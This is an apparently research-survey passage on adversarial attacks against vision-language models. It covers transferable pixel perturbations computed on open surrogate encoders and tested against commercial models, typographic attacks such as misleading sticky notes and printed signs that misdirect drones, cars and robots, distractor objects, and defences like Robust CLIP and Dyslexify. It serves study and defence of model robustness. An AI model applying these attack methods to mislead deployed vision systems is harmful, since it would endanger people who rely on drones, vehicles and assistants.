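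Like the grass around a cow, a non-robust feature of this kind is a surface cue, but people can't see it. Ilyas and colleagues also use these features to explain transfer. They argue that models trained on similar data learn similar features, so a perturbation that exploits those features misleads all of the models. They studied classifiers rather than question-answering models, but MCB and N2NMN share an encoder that came from image classification, so the same explanation could apply to both.

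Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features helped little under other training methods, including ones in which a model learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, while robust features remained useful. They therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a particular way of training.

Nakkiran (2019) replied to Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building perturbations that contain no useful features. He searched for perturbations that misled one classifier while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right label. These perturbations misled their intended classifier 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

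Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new classifier gave the true label for only 2.5% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content and called cats "deer". With ordinary perturbations, his version gave the true label for 23.7% of pictures, compared with 43.7% in the original experiment, and the shifted label for 40.4%. He used different limits and fewer search steps, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on how the tester makes the perturbations.

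Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that some adversarial examples are only faults of one model, and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that repairing such faults would still leave the examples that exploit useful features. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other models, and that a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features. Successes against a single model, such as Show-and-Fool's, could therefore come from either faults in that model or useful features.

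Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. They propose that the cause lies in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the overlaps add up to a strong false signal, much as small pixel changes do in the linear argument. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more overlap generally made the network easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it directly, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

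## Pixel changes against commercial vision-language models

Xu and colleagues calculated which pixel changes would mislead MCB and N2NMN. A tester cannot do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their parameters are secret, but can compute the changes on open image encoders and rely on their transfer to the commercial models. Transfer between MCB and N2NMN was easy to explain because the two models shared an encoder. The encoders of commercial models are unknown, so transfer to them needs another explanation.

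### Why a change can transfer

An image encoder turns pictures into vectors, so that pictures with similar content have similar vectors. CLIP, an open encoder used in many vision-language models, learned to do this by matching pictures with captions. Other encoders trained on similar material tend to learn similar features, even though the numbers in their vectors differ.

In these tests, the tester starts with a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a ship. The tester then changes pixels in the dog picture so that its vector in the open encoders moves towards the ship picture's. If the closed model's encoder responds to the same features, its vectors for the changed picture also move towards those of a ship, and the language part may then describe a ship.

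Some features are specific to one encoder. Nakkiran's perturbations misled one classifier but hardly transferred to ten others. Testers of commercial models instead look for changes that work on several open encoders at once. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) report that with one surrogate encoder, their method succeeded on 6% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 23% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. With three, the rates were 44.5%, 76.8% and 50.8%.

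In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks made with a single surrogate model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Using two surrogates raised the success rate to 41%, but using four raised it only to 45%, so a few surrogates seem to capture most of what the encoders share.

According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation must meet two conditions to transfer to another model. It must change the output of an encoder it was not computed on, and that change must carry through the projector and the language model and alter the answer.

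Zhang and colleagues also found that models rely on different parts of the same picture. They took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and a version of CLIP, the result was 0.11, about what two random choices of 20% would give (0.04 / 0.36). Two encoders can therefore agree on what a picture shows while relying on mostly different patches, which may be one reason transfer often fails.

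### From open models to GPT-5.4 and its successors

Two studies from 2023 began this line of work. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein attacked open models such as OpenFlamingo with full access to their parameters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues computed pixel changes on CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, then used them against open models including LLaVA. Their method, AttackVLM, moves the picture's vector towards that of a target text or picture (Wang, Luo and colleagues, *SGHA-Attack*, 2026).

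Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to commercial models with M-Attack, which randomly crops and resizes the picture during the search so that the changes do not depend on one exact framing. They claim in the paper's title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

M-Attack did much worse against the models of 2026. Yuan and colleagues reran it against GPT-5.4 on 1,000 pairs of pictures and succeeded on 23.4%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 21.9% success rate for M-Attack against the same model, with five surrogates instead of three. The paper's newer method reached 67.2%, so GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable to other pixel changes.

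In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a good starting perturbation for an existing attack. They tested the most recent models in these studies (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon), with reasoning switched off or set to low effort. No one appears to have published a result for GPT-6 Astra.

The table gives the success rates of each study's best method. In every study, each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels out of 255 (16/255). This limit is about nine times the step that changed the label of Goodfellow and colleagues' panda image, and a change of this size may be visible as a faint texture on smooth surfaces.

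| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, main test | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

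The last row does not show that the newest models are more robust, because Shahgir and colleagues used a different attack, different pictures and a different way of scoring. Jia and colleagues' two tests allow a better comparison because they used the same pictures. Between those two tests, attack success fell by about 8 points for OpenAI's models and 7 for Anthropic's, but rose by about 4 for Google's.

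Jia and colleagues chose some of their method's settings by how well they worked against the earlier models, which may explain part of the two falls. But an older attack, M-Attack-v2, showed the same pattern. Its success rate fell from 45.4% to 32.3% for OpenAI's models and from 72.3% to 66.9% for Anthropic's, and rose from 52.5% to 55.3% for Google's.

### What the studies count as a success

All three studies ask the model under test to describe both the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or more counts as a success. In the instructions that Shahgir and colleagues print, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details.

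A model can therefore fail the test by naming the target's main subject but getting the scene wrong. If the target shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach and the model describes the altered picture as a dog asleep on a sofa, the attack may well count as successful. Some of the successes in the table may be descriptions that match only the target's main subject.

The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. Shahgir and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, then had GPT-6.1 Terra score 36,000 of the same pairs of descriptions. The second judge's scores were 0.116 higher on average, which raised the success rate of one attack on six open models from 72.6% to 82.4%, and from 53.6% to 68.6% on a harder set of photographs. A ten-point difference between studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a difference between models.

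Some pairs might also match by chance. This seems rare for the commercial models, since AttackVLM scored only 0% or 1% against them in Yuan and colleagues' test of 100 pairs. Against Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, it scored 16%, while Yuan and colleagues' much stronger method scored 28%. Many of the apparent successes on Gemma may therefore be chance matches rather than effects of the perturbation.

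An attack that fails to produce its target description can still make the model describe the picture wrongly. Zini and colleagues tested both outcomes on four small open models, with full access to the encoders and a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. When the aim was only to change the description, they succeeded in at least 93% of cases for every model. Producing the target description was much harder, with success rates from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision therefore looks robust if only target descriptions count, even though its descriptions changed in 93% of cases in the other test. The commercial models may likewise have given wrong descriptions that the table does not count.

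Changing the text as well as the picture can make a test invalid. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, alter both a picture and its caption, then test whether a model still matches the two. Their method limits how many words it replaces but not what it replaces them with. If it changed "dog" to "cat", the caption would no longer fit the picture, and a model would be right to reject the match.

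### Where transfer is weak

Attacks on OpenAI's models had the lowest success rate in every row of the table. The reason is unclear because the designs of these models' image encoders, the parts that process images, are not public. Other studies suggest that the choice of encoder affects the success rate. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and 52%, 45% and 39% of the time on three others, though the paper presents these rounded figures as only indicative.

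Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found a larger gap between classifiers. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes a picture by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. One common method misled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of pictures and VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9%. It misled a vision transformer, which relates patches across the whole picture, on only 14.5%. A stronger method narrowed the gap but did not close it, misleading VGG-16 on 84.6% of pictures and the transformer on 46.3%.

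The success rate depends on the pictures as well as the model. When Shahgir and colleagues repeated their test on ObjectNet, a separate collection of object photographs, the rate fell from 36.8% to 17.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 72.1% to 49.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 50.7% to 36.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Compressing or filtering a picture can remove some of the perturbation before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs and averaged the success rate of their attack over six commercial models:

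| Treatment of the altered picture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained network that removes perturbations | 58.7% |

Ordinary compression hardly helped, and even DISCO left more than half of the attacks successful. DISCO worked better against M-Attack-v2, cutting its success rate from 63.8% to 29.7%. The 100 pairs were easier than average for the attack, which succeeded on 75.0% of the full 1,000 pairs against the same models. The table is therefore better for comparing treatments than for estimating how often an attack would work. Jia and colleagues did not test resizing as a defence, and the scores do not measure how much the filters harm descriptions of ordinary pictures.

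A tighter pixel limit weakened the attacks much more than compression did. Against six open models, the attack that Shahgir and colleagues built on succeeded on 61.6% of pictures at a limit of 16/255 and 22.5% at 8/255. The high rates for commercial models are therefore weak evidence of how those models would handle much fainter changes.

### Training an encoder to resist

Instead of cleaning the picture, developers can train the encoder so that small pixel changes hardly move its vectors. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust CLIP*. Their method needs neither labels nor captions:

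1. Keep a fixed copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and use it to compute a vector for each unaltered training picture.
2. For each picture, search for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original one.
3. Adjust the new encoder $E$ to bring the two vectors closer together, and repeat with other pictures.
4. Put the new encoder into the vision-language model in place of the old one, leaving the language part unchanged.

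In symbols, the training looks for the encoder that minimizes

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| E(x_i + \delta) - E_0(x_i) \big\|_2^2$$

The allowed perturbations include no change ($\delta = 0$), so the training also keeps the vectors of unaltered pictures close to their original values. The language part can therefore use them without retraining.

With the new encoder, open models such as LLaVA withstood attacks that had made them produce false captions chosen by the attacker. They did somewhat worse on unaltered pictures, and the drop was larger when the encoder was trained against larger pixel changes. This drop would follow from Ilyas and colleagues' account, because an encoder that doesn't use fragile features also loses the accuracy those features add on ordinary pictures.

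Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues limited pixel changes to 2/255 and 4/255 in training, but the 2026 tests on commercial models allowed 16/255. Jia and colleagues tested only defences that alter the picture itself, so their results do not show whether a robust encoder would resist the newer attacks.

The classifiers in Wang and colleagues' review give indirect evidence, because one had been trained on adversarial examples. At 16/255, it misclassified 39.7% of pictures under a simple transferred attack and 49.7% under a much stronger one. VGG-16 misclassified 36.5% under the simple attack and 84.6% under the stronger one. The adversarially trained classifier was thus much less sensitive to the choice of attack. But it probably also made many ordinary mistakes, since these error rates include pictures that a model would get wrong without an attack, and the vision transformer misclassified only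 7.5% under the simple attack.

### Seeing wrongly and reasoning wrongly

In one of Zini and colleagues' examples, a model describes a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. If the encoder turned the tank into vectors that resemble those of an ambulance, the language part of the model may have processed its input correctly. The Robust CLIP results support this reading, since replacing only the encoder prevented many of the errors.

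AddSent's distractors left the original paragraph intact, so the models still had the sentence containing the right answer but gave a wrong one. When a picture is perturbed, however, the information needed for the right answer may never reach the language part of the model.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models resist their attack. Switching reasoning on changed the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. They conclude that the perturbation corrupts perception before reasoning begins, and that further reasoning cannot repair the damage. The results fit this explanation, but describing a picture takes little reasoning. A task in which the false description conflicted with other information would be a better test, because reasoning could then reveal the error.

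The language part may also contribute to the errors. An encoder passes on vectors for many patches, and a perturbation need not corrupt them all. Zhang and colleagues found that an older method, VT-Attack, affected only about 41% of the patches most relevant to the picture's description. In one picture, much of a dog remained intact. A model that receives good evidence of a dog and false evidence of something else, but reports only the latter, has failed to detect a conflict in its input.

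A short description cannot show which of these happened, so testers could ask follow-up questions about the altered picture, such as whether the supposed ambulance has wheels or tracks and whether it carries a gun. Answers that all fit an ambulance would suggest that the encoder had lost the visual details that identified the tank. If the model called the vehicle an ambulance but also reported tracks and a gun, some of the right information would have reached the language part, which would have failed to use it.

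## Misleading words written in the picture

A tester can also mislead an image model by placing legible words in the picture, which is called a typographic attack. In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and the image encoder CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Unlike a pixel change, this attack needs no surrogate model or calculation. Anyone can see the label, so it is easier to judge whether the right answer has changed.

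### Why CLIP ties written words to things

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and it can compare their vectors directly. It learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*). Training made each picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own text and less similar to the vectors of the other texts in the same batch.

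To classify a picture, a tester writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a clock", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. If $E(x)$ is the vector of picture $x$, $T(c)$ the vector of the caption for label $c$, and $s$ a fixed scale factor, the probability of the label is

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s \cos(E(x),\, T(c))}}{\sum_k e^{\,s \cos(E(x),\, T(k))}}$$

The cosine measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a clock beside a note with the word "taxi". The encoder gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. With $s$ at 100, which is typical for CLIP, a difference of only 0.02 between the two cosines produces these percentages. The picture's vector may therefore resemble the clock caption almost as much as the taxi caption.

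Training an encoder to match pictures with captions does not teach it to distinguish seeing a thing from reading its name. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop front or a bottle, so an encoder that can read will match more pictures correctly. The written word "taxi" and the sight of a taxi both predict a caption about taxis, so training pushes their vectors closer together.

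### Sticky notes beside everyday objects

Westerhoff and colleagues built the largest collection of real photographs for testing how models handle misleading written words. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object with their own phones, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase. The set has 1,162 photographs and 206 different words or phrases. Each note names a wrong answer, so the set has no notes that are true but irrelevant.

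Each photograph has two altered copies. In one, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they put the same word back in a computer font. Comparing the copies separates the effect of the word from that of the note.

The researchers had 99 CLIP-type encoders choose between the object and the written word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and 36 points lower with the typed one. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Because the written word is always one of the two options, the test shows which of the two a model chooses, not how often it would choose "taxi" from hundreds of labels.

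The average includes thirteen encoders trained on the smaller datasets, whose scores changed by less than two points. They recognized only 73% to 91% of the objects when the note beside them was blank, and had probably not learned to read well enough for the word to affect their answers. At the other extreme, one of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders fell from 99.2% to 33.9% because it chose the written word in about two thirds of the photographs.

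Encoders of the same design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data. One trained on a large collection of web pictures scored 88.7%. The score fell to 71.2% when developers kept only the pictures from that collection that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches for their captions. CLIP would give a high rating to a picture that contains the words of its own caption, so this selection probably favoured pictures that teach an encoder to read.

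### Full vision-language models

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve full vision-language models, the newest from 2025. They asked each model which entity the picture showed and gave it the same two options. The table shows accuracy for two encoders on their own and eight of the full models.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (encoder) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
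| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (encoder) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

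The twelve full models lost an average of about 27 points to the handwritten words, nearly the same as the encoders alone, but individual losses ranged from 3 to 59 points. GPT-4o lost the least, although it reads text in pictures well, so the ability to read makes a typographic attack possible but does not guarantee that it succeeds.

The three LLaVA models in the table all use the OpenAI encoder from the first row. On its own, that encoder identified the object in only a third of the photographs, but the largest LLaVA model did so in 85%. The image vectors must therefore contain enough information about the object for a better language component to identify it.

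Another experiment suggests that the encoder is only part of the cause. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder, which lost 25 points on the notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new model still did no better on the notes than the original model. Size does not guarantee a high score either, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.0%.

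A high score on sticky notes may not carry over to other kinds of text. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored 99% on the notes. It scored only 54.8% on another set, for which a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each picture. Replacing that text with irrelevant words raised the score to 76.7%, so the misleading content caused many of the errors.

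### The attention heads that carry the word

A CLIP-type encoder keeps a summary vector in addition to the vectors for the patches of the picture. In each layer, small units called attention heads each assign weights to the patches and add a weighted mixture of their contents to the summary. CLIP then compares the final summary vector with the captions.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where the written word enters the summary vector. They put a wrong label on each picture and trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector after every layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. The object classifier improved gradually through the network. The word classifier did badly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half and reached over 99% accuracy by the last layer.

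To find the heads responsible, they added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. Let $A_t(x)$ be the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it updates the summary. The head's score is

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

In the smallest encoder, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed their attention directly. Moving a head's attention away from the patches reduced the written word's influence on the label, and moving it towards the patches increased that influence.

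#### What switching them off gains and costs

The defence Dyslexify goes through the heads in order of score and switches off each one if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. A head that is switched off no longer adds anything to the summary vector. The method stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest encoder and at most a tenth of the heads in any of the five encoders. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" in it, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

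Hufe and colleagues compared this with a simpler defence, in which a program finds text in the picture and blurs it. These are averages over the five encoders, calculated from their scores on pictures from 100 classes:

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 52.3% |
| Reading heads switched off | 81.0% | 72.4% |
| Text found and blurred | 81.2% | 76.8% |

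Blurring worked better than Dyslexify, but it has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify only has to switch off the attention heads once. Dyslexify is mainly valuable as evidence that reading and object recognition are partly separate inside the encoder, because switching off a small set of heads restored most of the lost accuracy while hardly affecting object recognition.

Dyslexify lowers the encoder's accuracy on tasks that require reading. On a test of matching pictures of words to a short list, average accuracy fell from about 65% to 44%. This loss matters little in some uses, such as analyzing pictures of skin lesions. On one set of these pictures, added words lowered a medical model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

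In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reading heads without testing each one. Their method draws random directions in the space of each head's output and calculates how much the attention on each patch contributes to them. If the contributions come mainly from patches with text, the method marks the head as a reading head. This takes 1,280 pictures and less than a minute per encoder. Altering the marked heads raised one large encoder's accuracy on one set of sticky-note photographs from 53.4% to 76.2%.

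The mechanism that explains CLIP's errors explains much less of the errors in full vision-language models. Liu and colleagues switched off such heads in the encoders of seven open models and asked questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points, though the abstract calls these "substantial gains". Many of these models have no summary vector and pass all the patch vectors to the language part, so the letters may reach it by other routes. For those models, Liu and colleagues had to select heads by their effect on the first patch vector instead, so they may have missed some that matter.

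### Two legible texts, of which models read one

Models of 2026 still have trouble with pictures in which two texts overlap. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures in which thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms another in the same place. In one, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". This tests reading, so it doesn't show whether a misleading word would make the same models misidentify an object, such as mistaking a clock for a taxi.

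They tested six commercial models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. With one prompt, they asked for all the text in the picture. With a second, guided prompt, they explained that there were two texts and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading as if the picture were blurred. The table gives the share of texts that people and models transcribed exactly.

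| Reader | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Outlines, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, simple prompt | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Models, guided prompt | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

The models cannot recognize the shaded letters while the thin, sharp outlines are present. Shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels removes the outlines, and the models then read the letters about as well as people did. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models prioritize fine detail when fine and coarse patterns occur together.

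With the guided prompt, the Gemini models usually returned two texts, but the second was almost never right. Sometimes it had a few correct letters with the rest filled in, but more often it had nothing to do with the shading. The models invented these texts despite instructions not to guess, and the results resemble the plausible answers a language prior can produce when the picture provides too little information.

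The human scores suggest that the items are valid, but only ten people took part, two for each group of 60 pictures, and they could look for as long as they liked from any distance. They also saw the pictures at both sizes, so the small version may have helped some of them read the shading in the large one. Still, this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 96% and at most 1%.

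### Whether relying on the label is an error

Labels are usually good evidence. People rely on the words to tell a jar marked "sugar" from one marked "salt" because the powders look alike. A model that ignored writing would do badly on medicine bottles, shop fronts and road signs. The tester's question can also be unclear. CLIP receives no question, only a set of captions to compare with the picture. If the picture shows a clock beside a note, and the most prominent word is "taxi", then "a photo of a taxi" is a poor caption but not an absurd one.

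The defence is weaker for the full models on the sticky-note test. The question asks what entity the picture shows, the clock is in plain view, and the models identify at least 97% of the objects when the note is blank. Since the picture is enough to answer the question, a careful person would treat the note as a separate object, give its word little weight, and answer "clock".

Lu and colleagues tested how words added to a picture mislead two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, by changing the words' meaning while leaving the rest of the picture alone. Across 600 pictures, average accuracy was 88.9% without the added text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the words raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing them or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from what the words meant, and little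 from the visual clutter they added.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words that varied in whether they could answer the question and whether they fitted the picture. When the words could answer the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if they also fitted the picture. When they could not, fitting the picture made little difference. The models thus used writing mainly when it offered a possible answer, as a person might use a label, but they gave it too much weight relative to what the picture showed.

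If a model errs only because it is unsure whether the tester is asking about the object or the writing, a clear instruction should remove most of the errors. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, which made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues had the model look for suspicious text before it answered. This corrected 19% to 29% of the errors the text had caused, but made 2% to 13% of the previously correct answers wrong.

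These results are evidence against ambiguity as the main cause, though neither instruction said explicitly that the question was about the object. A better control would ask two separate questions about the same photograph, one about which object is beside the note and one about what is written on the note. If a model answers "clock" and "taxi", it can distinguish the object from the text, and its earlier error probably came from how it interpreted the question. If it still calls the object a taxi, it has misidentified the clock. The guided prompt in the two-layer study already makes clear which text to read, so misunderstanding the request cannot explain the failures in that study.

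Any remedy also has to let models use writing when it is the right evidence. Lu and colleagues' defence, QuISE, makes two copies of the picture and replaces the suspicious words in each with different irrelevant ones. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE accepts it. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture, because the answer may depend on the words. QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors across four models and made about 1% of right answers wrong. On questions that require reading, however, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its normal score with QuISE, and only 40% when the method used a single copy.

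### Signs that misdirect drones and robots

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on CHAI, a study that placed misleading signs in front of systems that use vision-language models. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one in 68.1% of cases, and in 92% when the simulation ran as a continuous flight. The attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time against the driving system DriveLM, 95.5% against the drone tracking system CloudTrack, and more than 87% in physical tests with a robot vehicle.

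The sign "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led CloudTrack to mistake the car for a police car. People also identify police cars by their lettering and might make the same mistake, so this may not be a valid test item. The robot vehicle's error is harder to excuse. Its model identified an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" more weight than a careful driver would and concluded that it was safe to continue.

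Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that had to fetch an object and put it somewhere. They placed stickers bearing the object's name elsewhere in the room, and the attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials. Because the robot stored the false label in its map of the room, the error persisted once the sticker was out of view, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong thing. However, this rate is for a modified robot. Its original object detector was not susceptible to such labels, so the researchers added CLIP and let it overrule the detector.

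## Irrelevant objects, notes and extra pictures

A note reading "taxi" beside a clock suggests a wrong answer to a question about the clock. A picture can also mislead a model when nothing in it is false or hidden. For example, a photograph of a kitchen may show a dozen objects besides the one in the question. The model may fail to find the relevant object, which is a selection failure, or find it but let the other objects affect its answer, which is interference.

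Three studies added true but irrelevant objects, notes or whole pictures to visual questions. None of them measured how well people answer the altered items.

### Objects placed beside the target

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, built a test called Idis. The model has to say which of nine categories, such as bird, fish or vehicle, best describes the main object in a picture. The researchers took 4,050 photographs with one clear object each and had an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, add one to four more. The added objects were of three kinds:

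- Aligned objects suggest the right category, such as a birdcage beside a bird.
- Conflicting objects suggest a wrong one, such as a birdcage beside a car.
- Irrelevant objects, such as an umbrella, suggest none of the nine.

People inspected the edited pictures and had the editor redo 367 of 48,600, for instance because the target had disappeared or the new object covered it.

The researchers tested four open reasoning models from 2025 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Conflicting objects lowered the open models' accuracy most, and aligned objects lowered it least. In a separate set with objects pasted in at fixed sizes, widening the objects from 25% to 45% of the picture's width lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 92.9% to 88.3% for R1-OneVision.

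In one photograph of a ray, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking described a flat, disc-shaped body with a tail, recognized the ray and answered "Fish". After the editor added a tire, the model called the animal a sea slug, judged the tire more prominent and answered "Vehicle". Both kinds of failure may have contributed, since the model picked the wrong main object and also mistook the ray for an animal that is not a fish. The correct answer is also somewhat debatable, because a person might call a large tire the main object.

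#### Counting attributes in the written reasoning

Models often write longer reasoning when given irrelevant text. Idis showed no such increase with irrelevant objects. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 397 tokens with one conflicting object and 361 with four, although its accuracy fell.

To find out what had changed, Bae and colleagues gave the written reasoning to another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It listed every word or phrase that named a visible attribute or object, such as "long tail" or "tire", and assigned each to one of the nine categories or to "other". The researchers then calculated the share that belonged to the distractors:

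$$r = \frac{\text{number of distractor attributes}}{\text{number of all attributes}}$$

As the researchers added objects, the models listed about the same total number of attributes, but more of them concerned irrelevant things, so $r$ rose. Accuracy was above 97% when $r$ was below 20%, and close to zero when it was above 50%. A second language model and a differently worded instruction gave similar counts, with correlations of about 0.8.

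The link between $r$ and accuracy is partly a product of the method. Category names count as attributes, so reasoning that settles on "vehicle" and repeats the word raises $r$ whatever led to that conclusion. A further experiment gives better evidence of cause. Bae and colleagues kept the finished reasoning but stopped the final answer from drawing directly on certain words in it. Accuracy rose when they blocked the words about the distractors and fell when they blocked those about the target. So what a model writes about the distractors contributes to its error, though this doesn't explain why it writes about them.

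Within each condition, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, but difficult pictures could cause both. When the researchers set a token limit in the prompt, the open models wrote much more than usual and were about as accurate, which suggests that length itself did little harm. But Gemini 3 Flash did worse on a high reasoning setting than on a low one.

Telling the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its own features raised accuracy by just 0.5 to 1.2 points. On Waterbirds, an older test in which the background can be misleading, the four models classified 93% to 94% of birds correctly when the background matched but only 57% to 81% when it didn't. The same instruction raised accuracy on the mismatched images by 2 to 4 points.

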